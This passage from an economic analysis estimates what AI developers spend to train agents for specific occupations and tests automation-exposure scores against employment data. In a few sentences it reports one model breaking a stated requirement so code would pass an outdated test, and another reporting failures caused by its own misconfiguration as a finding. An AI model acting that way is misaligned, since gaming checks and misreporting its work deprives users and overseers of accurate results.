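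In surveys, large employers were also more likely to be early users of AI. A 2023 paper by McElheran and colleagues, cited by Svanberg and colleagues, found that fewer than 6% of US firms used AI-related technologies, but those firms had 18% of all employees. A study of software in general, cited by Brookings, found that 250 firms accounted for 85% of private spending on software developed in-house between 2009 and 2018. These figures don't show that fixed costs are the reason, since large firms also have more technical staff and better records.

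The savings from a shared system depend on the occupation's total wage bill rather than a single employer's. In the example, the larger occupation would be worth about $131 million to a developer over five years and the smaller one about $13 million, so the developer would have more reason to start with the larger. But both amounts are well above the $2.87 million engineering cost. A shared system for the bakery task would break even with 220 bakers nationwide, or about 730 if the developer could capture only 30% of the savings, and hardly any occupation is that small.

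These costs are so far below the $50 million in the earlier example that a small wage bill would protect almost nobody from automation. The size of the wage bill could still affect which occupations developers automate first if they are short of engineers.

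## What AI developers pay to teach a skill, and how far it carries over

For office work, developers train language-model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks using ordinary software. Teaching an agent a new kind of work requires copies of the software to practice in, tasks with graders, and computing power for the training runs. Developers don't publish what they spend on any one occupation, but reporters and vendors have revealed enough prices for a rough estimate.

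### Spending on tasks and environments

According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments over the following year. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say they believe OpenAI spends even more on data. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of data labeling, and it came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance.

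Computing costs far more than environments. Epoch AI's Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $40 billion a year. Spending $1 billion a year on environments would add only 2.5% to that. But much of the computing presumably serves customers or trains the base model, so it isn't a cost of teaching any particular occupation.

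Barber and Denain collected most of the public figures on prices:

| What the developer buys | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| A vendor's services for one quarter | Often six or seven figures |

Exclusive rights to a set of tasks cost four to five times as much as shared access. A vendor that sells the same tasks to several developers spreads the fixed cost over all of them.

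A copy of Slack can help train a model for any job in which people use Slack, so its cost is shared across occupations. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought copies of hundreds of websites and reuses them for later models. Even 500 copies at $20,000 each would cost only $10 million. The training tasks are more specific to the work, so the tasks and the computing to train on them probably make up most of the cost specific to each occupation.

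Many of the people who supply these figures benefit if developers believe that good data are expensive and worth the price. Mercor, Surge AI and Mechanize sell tasks or environments, as do several of Barber and Denain's interviewees. Investors have a large financial interest too. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that Fleet, a two-year-old company that sells such environments, reached a valuation of $750 million. The price range for tasks is more credible than most of these figures, because a researcher at an AI developer confirmed it.

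### The dispute over computing per task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue for Mechanize that developers should buy better tasks because training on each one is so expensive. They expected that within a year a single attempt at a task would run to about 500,000 tokens. They valued computing at $15 per million tokens, the price customers paid to use the model Grok 4, and assumed 64 attempts in each training run and five runs per task. The computing then costs

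500,000 × ($15 ÷ 1,000,000) × 64 × 5 = $2,400 per task

A developer that paid only $100 for the task would risk wasting $2,400 of computing on poor material. Erdil and colleagues therefore predicted in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that the computing for a hard software task costs only $10 to $1,000. It assumed 100 to 1,000 attempts, at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's total of 320 attempts is within that range, so the estimates differ almost entirely because Mechanize puts the cost of an attempt at $7.50.

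Mechanize's figure looks high for a typical task. It values computing at the price customers pay, which is more than it costs the developer. Erdil and colleagues defend this by arguing that the developer could have sold the computing instead, but that is true only if customers would have bought it. Many tasks are also shorter than they assume. Surge AI says that tasks in one of its environments generally take 80,000 to 100,000 tokens, which would reduce Mechanize's total to between $384 and $480.

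One reader of the Redwood post thought its figure was too low. The reader expected a training run to have 100 steps of about 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts, which would cost $1,000 to $10,000 at the post's prices. But developers normally spread a run's attempts over many tasks, so the cost of a whole run is a poor estimate of the cost of one task.

### From the cost of a task to the cost of an occupation

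Neither side's figure gives the training cost of an occupation, because nobody knows how many tasks it takes to teach one. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) does report how much a model improved after training on a known number of tasks. Mercor trained the open model Qwen3.5-397B on 1,928 tasks in management consulting, investment banking and corporate law. Each task takes place in a simulated company with dozens of documents, plus email and chat. On 480 new tasks of the same kind, the share the model completed on a single attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

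At $2,000 per task, plus Mechanize's $2,400 for computing, this training would cost about $8.5 million. In the earlier example of workers earning $60,000, a developer could recover that from an occupation of about 520 workers. However, a model that fails almost three-quarters of its tasks can't do much of anyone's job. If an acceptable standard required 100 times as much training, the cost would be about $850 million, and the developer would need about 52,000 workers to break even. A cost of $8.5 million would protect almost no workers from automation, while $850 million is close to the $1 billion example, in which about half of the occupations counted were too small to automate.

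Developers can't be paying the higher figure for many occupations yet, because a budget of $1 billion a year for environments would cover only a few projects of that size, even if the developer paid for computing separately.

Some of the necessary work is engineering that benefits many occupations. Before training a smaller model, Mercor fixed the software that connected it to its tools. The slide-making tool, for example, had returned no output even when it succeeded. These fixes alone raised the model's average score from 22.74% to 28.69%, about as much as a full pass through the training tasks would have raised it without the fixes.

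Expert time could keep training costs high even if computing gets cheaper. In October 2026, lawyers could earn $400 an hour training models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, having one lawyer work through a ten-hour task once costs $4,000, not including the cost of writing a grader for it.

Experts also find it harder to write useful tasks as models improve. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI’s Models Are Getting Too Smart For Their Human Teachers*, quotes one who used to come up with three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 couldn't do, but found this harder with GPT-5. Foody describes a team of 100 people hired to find an agent's mistakes. At first all of them found some, but six months later only 20 could. When the team gave the agent more tools and tasks that would take a person over ten hours, all 100 found mistakes again.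 Costs could therefore fall slowly until AI systems can write good tasks themselves, and in the timing model, small occupations take a long time to be automated when costs fall slowly.

Money may not be the main constraint. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the hardest part of producing more tasks was maintaining quality. One founder found it fairly easy to hire experts but hard to manage them and check their work. If money isn't the main constraint, the queue model describes developers' choices better than the threshold model.

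### Which occupations get the money

Developers started with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and programming tasks are still the most in demand. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for "what's valuable and what is quantifiable", and expected rapid growth in office tasks such as filing expense reports.

Training AI to program is also unusually cheap. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated process, SWE-rebench, that starts with 450,000 code changes from the website GitHub and keeps only those that came with tests. It runs the tests on the old code to confirm that at least one fails, applies the programmer's change, and confirms that they now pass. This produced 21,336 usable tasks. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost about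 $5 million to $49 million.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Anson Ho predicts that developers will put coding ahead of writing. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with about 350,000 writing jobs with pay of around $70,000, so the wage bill for software is about nine times as large. It is also easier to tell whether a program works than whether an article is good. Size, codifiability and the supply of public records all favor programming, so its lead doesn't show which of them matters most.

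Management and law make better test cases because the work is well paid but hard to check. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used language models to match tasks from 43 benchmarks (standard tests) for AI agents to O*NET's occupations and work activities. They then compared the results with employment and pay. Human reviewers checked 90 of the matches and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

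The benchmark tasks are overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, which Wang and colleagues put at 7.6% of US employment. Other fields that involve a lot of digital work get very little attention:

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Personal care, which is poorly paid and mostly physical, is also underrepresented. The work activities that the benchmarks test are mostly getting information and using computers, and rarely dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers favor work that is easy to describe and verify over economically valuable work. This supports the codifiability prediction over the wage bill prediction, at least for the choice of what to measure.

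But benchmarks are an imperfect guide to spending, because academic researchers can publish them without recovering the cost from customers, and developers buy most of their training tasks privately. Those purchases seem to be spreading to well-paid professions. Mercor's tasks cover banking, consulting and law, and Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (2026) say the experts who worked on its benchmark included vice presidents and managing directors. Kourabi and Patel describe how finance professionals, doctors and lawyers design tasks, write solutions and set scoring rubrics. A developer can therefore pay to make work easier to grade if the wage bill for that work is large enough to justify the cost.

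OpenAI explicitly considered economic size when it designed GDPval, its test of AI on real job tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, the company picked 44 occupations from sectors that account for more than 5% of the economy. Experts with an average of 14 years of experience helped create more than 1,000 tasks, such as preparing a tax return for a fictitious person. Other experts compare the AI's answer with a human one without relying on a single correct result, so GDPval can cover work that a computer can't grade. But Kourabi and Patel say it leans toward unusually specific digital tasks.

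In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say they think it is a mistake to select fields by their share of GDP. They designed GDPx around fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, and left out government and real estate. They did this partly because many tasks already aren't worth the price of using Claude Fable 5.2. So the running cost can rule out even a large occupation if each piece of work is worth too little. If developers think the same way, they might serve a few thousand chip designers before a much larger number of clerks.

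Workers might choose different tasks to automate. *JobBench* (2026) selects tasks that experts say they most want to delegate, and criticizes other workplace benchmarks for choosing tasks mainly by economic value. Developers have more reason to follow these preferences if workers, rather than their employers, decide which tools to use.

### Can one general model learn most jobs at once?

The fixed-cost argument fails if developers don't have to train models for each occupation separately. OpenAI offers a single model, GPT-6 Astra, for filling out forms, updating customer records, drafting documents, analyzing scientific data and testing websites. If general training teaches a model to do the work of most occupations, the developer has no separate cost to recover for bookkeeping or court reporting, and the number of people in an occupation no longer affects how soon it is automated. The order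 in which occupations are automated would instead depend on pay, running costs and the reliability of the general model.

Some evidence suggests that skills can carry over broadly. Surge AI trained a version of Qwen3.5 on long office tasks in 27 categories, none of which involved programming. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of changing real software, rose by 5.8 percentage points.

Surge compared the model's work before and after training to find out why. In one programming task, the untrained model began correctly but broke an explicit requirement so that its code would pass an outdated test, while the trained model followed the requirement. In a task about choosing university courses, the untrained model noticed that a course was ineligible but later selected it anyway, and the trained model chose an eligible one. Surge concludes that the office tasks taught the model to keep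 track of its goal and check its progress, but added little knowledge of any field.

Surge sells training data, so it has an interest in showing that its tasks have wide benefits. Its explanation is plausible, but it limits how far the result applies. The model already knew how to program, so better working habits helped it use that knowledge. Those habits would help much less with work that depends on knowledge the model didn't have. Calculating φ, the share of the training requirement that transfers, would also require knowing how much the same spending on programming tasks would have raised the score.

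Mercor found a similar effect. After training in banking, consulting and law, its models also did better on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. Most of the original gains remained when Mercor ran the models with different tools. But scores on two tests of academic knowledge and reasoning didn't measurably change.

Occupations also overlap enough for some training to serve several of them. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) uses this overlap to keep the number of tasks manageable. It groups work from 287 computer-related occupations by skill and designs tasks for each group, and these tasks cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations.

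But training for a particular field still seems worthwhile. In Mercor's January 2026 experiment, training on fewer than 1,000 expert tasks nearly doubled an open model's overall score and tripled its score in corporate law. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which training on almost 2,000 tasks helped another open model reach first place in corporate law. That model ranked only fourth overall, so its lead in law didn't extend to banking and consulting.

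Training on mathematics may carry over to other skills less than training on office work does. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that math tasks were easy to create but didn't improve other abilities as much, and another thought that demand for them might be shrinking. Even the best general models are better at some skills than others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

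Microsoft AI (2026) trained three specialist models from the same base: one for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for programming and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. This suggests that training in one specialty doesn't fully carry over to the others. But three specialties are far fewer than the hundreds of occupations in US statistics, so developers may pay a separate training cost for each broad family of work rather than for each occupation.

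The evidence so far suggests that good working habits carry over widely, so a developer can pay to teach them once, while professional standards and specialized knowledge seem to carry over less. An occupation that mainly requires common office skills could therefore be automated early even if it is small. A small occupation that requires unusual knowledge would be automated later, unless it is closely related to a larger one.

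### What models still can't do at work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six models on work from their organization, Epoch, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standard they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task.

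In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. In general, the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment, as the codifiability prediction implies.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Again, none met Epoch's standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A top general score evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular organization's work. The models may fall short because developers haven't trained them for this kind of work, or because they still lack good general working habits.

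A very small market can benefit from general progress in AI. Hong and colleagues removed basic chart-making, one of Epoch's tasks, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step. A research group of Epoch's size could hardly justify paying to train a model to make its charts, but it didn't have to because a general model became good enough.

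The remaining gaps look larger on some tests than on others. GPT-5.2's work on GDPval matched or beat experts' work about 71% of the time, according to Kourabi and Patel. On GDPx, the top score in November 2026 was only 19.3%, from GPT-6.2 Astra, although safety filters lowered some models' scores. Ho noted in February that AI's economic effects were still muted after models matched experts on GDPval. He thinks that benchmarks favor neatly defined tasks, while real work is messier and people shift to whatever AI still can't do.

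The next general model might fix these failures, so they don't prove that each occupation needs its own training. A better test would compare how fast models improve in fields where developers buy data and in fields where they buy none. If the rates are similar, an occupation's wage bill should be of little use in predicting when it will be automated.

### Learning on the job

Developers could also avoid training for each occupation by building systems that learn at work, as new employees do. The employer would then pay to teach its own copy, through supervisors' time, corrections and the cost of early mistakes. Suppose teaching costs k and the employer has n workers doing the job. With the earlier notation, the employer keeps a share 1 − s of the savings, and teaching the system is worthwhile if

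n × M × (1 − s) × a × w > k

If workers earn $60,000, and again 20% of their work is automated and 30% of the saving goes to the developer, the employer gains $8,400 a year per worker, worth about $38,000 over five years. An employer therefore needs at least 27 such workers to recover a teaching cost of $1 million, three to recover $100,000, and one to recover $20,000.

This condition doesn't depend on the occupation's national size. When teaching an AI the job is expensive, the largest employers would automate first, as with vision systems that firms build for themselves. Even the smallest employers could automate if teaching took no more effort than explaining the job to a new colleague, so working for a small employer would offer little protection.

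Epoch's experience suggests that teaching a model on the job was still unreliable in 2026. In his February experiment, Ho asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article and gave it about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions fixed some problems but introduced others, and he decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch. In October, the much newer Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered chart. Ho expects models to get better at continual learning, which would let them build up this kind of knowledge.

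The national wage bill would matter again if developers could pool what their systems learn at different workplaces. Each employer would then help train the system for the next, and occupations with many workers would usually provide the most training data. Farboodi and colleagues model a similar feedback. Developers already do some limited pooling. Kourabi and Patel say that the coding-software companies Windsurf and Cursor have trained competitive models on their users' data.

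Pooling lessons across firms is harder when the lessons are confidential. An accounting firm might let a system learn from its clients' books but forbid the developer from using those lessons to serve a competitor. Each firm would then have to teach its own copy, which would give large firms an advantage over small ones even if the occupation's total wage bill were enormous.

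## Do codifiability and data predict automation?

AI developers spend most readily on automating work that is easy to check and leaves plenty of records. If those features decide which work AI takes over, the occupations that have them should lose jobs first. Economists have been scoring occupations for exposure to automation since 2013, so the oldest scores can now be tested as forecasts.

### Two influential sets of scores

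Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known early automation scores in 2013. According to Epoch AI's review of attempts to predict automation, they asked AI researchers whether machines could soon do all the work of each of 70 occupations. They then estimated how the answers related to nine O*NET ratings of perception and handling objects, creativity, and social skill, and used the results to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for about 47% of US jobs.

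Scoring tasks instead of whole occupations gave a lower estimate of the share of jobs at high risk of automation. In 2016 Arntz and colleagues put it at 9% across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors scored tasks by whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a worker needs, with no loss of quality. A task scored 1 if the model alone would be enough, 0.5 if it would also need extra software, and 0 otherwise. Both people and GPT-4 rated the tasks. About 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

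Halving the time a task takes doesn't necessarily replace the worker. An accountant who finishes reports twice as fast might lose the job or take on more clients. The scores also assume that a job is the sum of its tasks. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Exposure Scores* that Eloundou's team acknowledged this assumption and warned that if it is wrong, the team's own analysis "would largely be invalidated". Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* says more bluntly that exposure scores in general "are not measurements; they are conjecture".

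### How the 2013 scores turned out

In *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment in 70 occupations between 2019 and 2024. The last column below gives the median of their figures for individual occupations.

| Risk of automation | Occupations | Average change in employment | Median change |
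|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | −3.5% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | −6% | −7.5% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +0.5% |

The scores predicted the broad direction correctly, since only the low-risk group grew, but they were less accurate in ordering the other two groups. The averages also count every occupation equally, regardless of size. Employment of fashion models rose 131%, and without them the high-risk average would be about −6%, the same as for moderate risk. The low-risk average also depends on a few large gains, such as 55% for prosthodontists, while the typical low-risk occupation barely grew.

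Telemarketers had the largest decline, at 51%, followed by switchboard operators at 47%. Telephone companies had been replacing operators for a century, so that decline was predictable without a theory of AI. The pandemic also changed employment a great deal during these years, for reasons unrelated to automation.

Broady and colleagues studied occupations listed as those where Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, was most or least useful in 2024. Between 2019 and 2024, total employment rose 4% in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell 1% where it was least useful, the opposite of what we would expect if AI were simply displacing workers. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so employers had little AI of this kind to use for most of the period. In the final year the pattern reversed, and employment fell by about half a percent where Copilot was most useful and grew 2.4%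 where it was least useful.

### Scoring what AI could learn by practicing

A score based on what AI can do today goes out of date as models improve. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to avoid this by asking how feasible it would be to train AI on each task through reinforcement learning. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate 17,951 O*NET tasks from 894 occupations.

The model first classifies each task by whether it requires a human body. Those that do (40.7%) score zero. This rule deliberately excludes robots, because the index covers only training that takes place in software. Each remaining task gets a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

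| Dimension | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Verification | An objective test of success, such as whether a program compiles |
| Simulability | A work setting that a developer can copy cheaply in software |
| Observability | Access to all the information that matters |
| Variability | Instances of the task that resemble one another |
| Decision depth | Short chains of decisions |
| Feedback | Frequent and detailed signals of how the work is going |
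| Tool access | Software that the system can operate through commands instead of a screen |
| Tangible output | A finished product that a grader can inspect on its own |

If S is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is

(S − 1) ÷ 9 × 100

A task that averages 7 therefore gets 67. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by each task's importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 71, followed by correspondence clerks and proofreaders at 69. Payroll clerks score 66 and bookkeeping clerks 62. Dishwashers, stonemasons, pile driver operators and paperhangers all score zero because none of their tasks passes the gate.

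Because the index is an average, high scores on some criteria can offset a very low score on an essential one. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink describe simulability as a prerequisite, without which training is impractical. Yet a task with the lowest possible score for simulability and perfect scores for everything else would get 87.5, well above any occupation in the index. In the break-even model, one missing ingredient can make the fixed training cost enormous even if all the others cost little.

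None of the eight dimensions measures how many records of the work exist, so the index mainly measures codifiability in the newer sense of whether a developer can check the work.

Its overall correlation with Eloundou's scores is 0.88, but much of that comes from physical work, which scores low on both. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared only the 10,608 tasks that passed the gate, the correlation fell to 0.15, so one score explains about 2% of the variation in the other. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because some manual occupations had only one or two administrative tasks left to compare. Still, the two scores mostly match on which jobs require physical work and differ on which desk jobs AI could learn.

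Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists score high on Eloundou's measure and low on the newer index. A language model can help with their writing, but developers would struggle to simulate their work or grade the results. Railroad conductors, gas plant operators and aircraft cargo supervisors score low on Eloundou's measure and high on the newer index. Like power plant operators, they write little but do work that is easy to check.

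The index also rises with pay. Among occupations of similar seniority, one that pays twice as much scores about 8.5 points higher on average, although scores fall for the best-paid tenth or so of workers. This makes the fixed-cost argument harder to test, because if well-paid desk jobs are automated early, either their pay or their codifiability could be the reason.

### What happened to job openings

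Three of the index's top ten occupations are also in the Chicago Fed's comparison, and employment in all three fell between 2019 and 2024: by 40% for statistical assistants, 33% for proofreaders and 16% for brokerage clerks. Among the bottom ten, employment fell by 8% for dishwashers and 14% for pile driver operators, but did not fall for paving equipment operators. Six occupations are too few to prove anything, and these declines mostly came before developers made heavy use of reinforcement learning. The index may just identify jobs that ordinary software was already eliminating.

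Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink ran a better test on monthly US job postings for 867 occupations, up to November 2025. They used a difference-in-differences model, which compares the change in postings after ChatGPT's release between occupations with high and low scores. They compared occupations in the same broad group in the same month, so a slump in all office work, for example, can't produce the result.

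Postings fell 2.9% more for each standard deviation increase in the index, with a p-value of 0.085. If the index were unrelated to postings, chance would produce an estimate at least this far from zero about one time in twelve. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% fewer postings to slightly more. Postings for high- and low-scoring occupations followed similar paths until late 2024, then began to diverge. This timing fits an effect of reinforcement learning, but there is only about a year of evidence since then.

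This result is too weak to forecast which occupations will be automated first, but it justifies repeating the test with later data. The regression also has no measure of data availability or the wage bill, so it can't show which of the three predictions accounts for the result. Even within a broad group, the gate could explain much of the result. For example, office and administrative work includes both data entry keyers and mail carriers. If postings fell for keyers but not for carriers, we would learn little about which desk jobs are easiest to check.

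Dating the effects of AI from November 2022 can also mislead. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues that exposed occupations were already weakening by then. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found similar trends before late 2024, which makes this less of a worry for their index, but other causes could still have affected postings after that.

### Scoring data and tacit knowledge separately

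In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) scored data and tacit knowledge separately. The index is based on Moravec's paradox, the observation that many things people find easy are hard for machines, and vice versa. One explanation is that evolution has had much longer to perfect skills such as seeing and grasping than to perfect mathematics. If so, healthy people should differ little in the older skills and a lot in the newer ones.

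Schaal had three language models score about 19,000 tasks on four criteria: how much trained workers differ in performance, how many examples of the task exist online, how little tacit knowledge it requires, and how small an advantage the human brain has over a neural network. Each score runs from 0 to 2, where 2 means easiest to automate, and the index is the average of the four. Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers score among the highest, and riggers and power-line installers among the lowest.

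Debugging software gets a 2 for data, because programmers have posted vast numbers of examples online, while adjusting a machine by feel and sound gets a 0. On tacit knowledge, copying paper forms into a spreadsheet gets a 2, and inspecting a venue before an event gets a 0, because spotting hidden problems takes experience.

The tacit knowledge score is negatively correlated with the other three. Occupations with plenty of data online tend to require more tacit knowledge, so the two measures often give opposite predictions. Averaging the scores hides this, because an occupation with abundant data and a lot of tacit knowledge can get the same average as one with hardly any of either.

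However, Schaal instructs the models to consider whether entry-level workers usually do the task or whether it takes years of training. That criterion is closer to seniority than to knowledge that nobody can put into words. Feng and Graetz similarly separated the training a person needs from the difficulty of engineering a machine. Tax law, for example, takes years to learn even though it is all written down. The data score has a similar weakness, since it counts what is online but not the confidential records an employer might share with a developer.

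Eloundou's scores seem to reflect the supply of data more than the absence of tacit knowledge. Holding eight older measures constant, an occupation with the highest possible Eloundou score has a data score 0.74 points higher than one with the lowest, while their tacit knowledge scores differ by only 0.19 points.

Schaal found no clear relationship between the overall index and the number of people in an occupation, which should make it easier to separate the effects of these features from the effect of headcount. But Schaal compared the index with other scores, not with later job losses, so the comparison doesn't show whether data or tacit knowledge better predicts automation.

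### Scores that disagree

If exposure scores measured a real property of occupations, different methods should produce similar rankings. Epoch AI compared several older methods and found little agreement. The two AI-focused measures that agreed best explained only 8% of each other's variation. One of them links occupations to AI's performance on standard tests, and the other rates how suitable their activities are for machine learning. A third, based on overlap between job descriptions and AI patents, was unrelated to either.

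Yet in a study described by Epoch AI, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that, by all three measures, firms with more exposed work advertised more AI jobs and fewer of the exposed ones, though the result was less reliable for the machine learning ratings. This shows that each score contains some information, but a forecaster needs more than that to rank occupations, because the three rankings barely resemble one another and can't all be right about which occupations will be automated first.

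Recent scores agree better. Schaal's index has a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou's. But language models produced most of the recent scores from the same O*NET descriptions, so the scores may contain the same errors. The overall level of exposure can also vary between models. Lund and colleagues report that when Yin and colleagues applied Eloundou's instructions using three newer models, the highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that combine mental and physical work.

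*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) found that the five most exposed occupations differ substantially between measures. Some measures rank engineering or low-skill manual work highest, and others mathematical analysis.

### Do the scores predict unemployment?

Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, tested older scores against monthly records from state unemployment insurance offices between 2010 and 2020. They measured each occupation's unemployment risk, the chance that one of its workers is unemployed. By Bayes' theorem,

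risk = share of the unemployed × unemployment rate ÷ share of the workforce

If an occupation has 5% of a state's workforce but 10% of its unemployed, and the state's unemployment rate is 4%, the occupation's risk is 8%.

No single score predicted unemployment risk well. An earlier version, *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023), shows that the scores have little in common, with one explaining 11% of the variation in another on average (median 7%). A weighted combination of five sets of scores did much better, explaining 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk, according to Lund and colleagues. When Frank and colleagues added this combination to a model that already included education, skills and region, the share explained rose by 18 percentage points to 75.5%.

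That is a real improvement, but the combination weights the most informative scores more heavily. If those weights were chosen using the same unemployment data, the result partly reflects a fit to past data and would probably be weaker in a new period. The records also end before ChatGPT's release, so they mostly reflect earlier software and machinery. The combination includes no estimate of the fixed training cost, so the result can't show whether that cost would have been a better predictor.

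Unemployment is an imperfect measure of automation. Employers can shrink an occupation such as bookkeeping by not replacing people who leave, so nobody has to claim benefits. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* notes that an occupation's share of employment over time has no consistent relationship with its unemployment risk.

Evidence from the ChatGPT era is mixed. Lund and colleagues describe an index whose creators rescore occupations as AI improves. Between early 2023 and early 2025, a 10-point higher score was associated with a decline in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This estimate looks too large, because a 30-point gap would imply a decline of at least 17 percentage points in two years, while the Chicago Fed's most AI-suited occupations lost only half a percent of their jobs between 2023 and 2024. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic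 rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022.

### Pulling data and codifiability apart

Data and codifiability are hard to separate because work done on a computer, such as programming, tends to have both, while manual work usually has neither. Developers can also generate data for work that is easy to check, as MiniMax does with spreadsheets. A simple correlation between data and automation might therefore be due to how easy the work is to check, and a correlation between ease of checking and automation might be due to the data.

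Li and colleagues' image-recognition experiments are a rare case in which task complexity varies while the amount of data stays fixed. The same small system, trained on the same number of images, saves much less labor when it must choose among 500 categories instead of two. Their formula implies that doubling the images for the 500-category task would raise the saving only from 35% to about 36%, while doubling the training steps would raise it to about 46%. At this scale, task complexity affects the saving far more than additional data does.

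A lack of data can still hold back automation of a complex task. Li and colleagues estimate how well extra training steps can substitute for images, where 0 means not at all. Their estimate falls from 0.98 with two categories to 0.69 with 500, so extra computing is a weaker substitute for missing images when the task is more complex. However, complexity is not quite the same as codifiability, and the system in this example already had 25,000 labeled images, so the result may not apply to an occupation with almost no records.

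Experiments on employers can also isolate one feature of the work. *Will AI Replace Juniors* (2026) described either a more complex or a less complex task to firms and asked how likely they were to use AI for it instead of hiring another entry-level employee. Complexity made firms less willing to use AI in place of the hire. Only the task description varied, so differences in firms' records shouldn't explain the result. But the experiment measures what managers say they would do, and they may be wrong about what AI can handle.

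The most useful occupations for telling the two predictions apart have one feature without the other:

| | Results are easy to check | People disagree about what is good |
|---|---|---|
| **Many public records** | Programming | Composing music, writing fiction |
| **Few public records** | Running a gas or chemical plant | Psychotherapy |

Companies such as Suno and ElevenLabs already sell systems that produce finished songs from a written description, even though there is no agreed test of a good song. If codifiability decided the order of automation, AI would have come to music late. But musicians have left an enormous public record of their work, and a model can learn to imitate recordings without anyone defining success, so for this kind of task plentiful data seem to have been enough. Musicians' jobs haven't necessarily gone, since many musicians perform live or teach. Employment of writers,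 who are in a similar position, rose 4% between 2019 and 2024.

Plant operators do codifiable work, but few of a plant's operating records are public. AI may be able to learn such work without records, though this would be harder than learning a game. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero mastered Go in 2017 by playing against itself, with no human games, because the rules determine who has won. A plant is much harder to simulate, and a mistake in a real one can cause an explosion.

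There is little sign so far that AI is replacing plant operators. Employment of gas compressor and pumping station operators rose 49% between 2019 and 2024, according to the Chicago Fed. This is weak evidence against codifiability as a predictor, because developers had hardly begun training language models in simulated workplaces. These occupations are also small, so a large fixed training cost would delay their automation even if the work were ideal for reinforcement learning. A fairer test would compare plant operators with an occupation that is just as small and well paid, and whose results are just as easy to check, but whose records are public.

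## Is occupation size visible in usage and employment data?

If developers automate large occupations first, people in those occupations should already be handing more of their work to AI, and employers should be hiring fewer of them. Anthropic and OpenAI publish data on the tasks people use their models for, and payroll records show which occupations are shrinking.

### Use per worker

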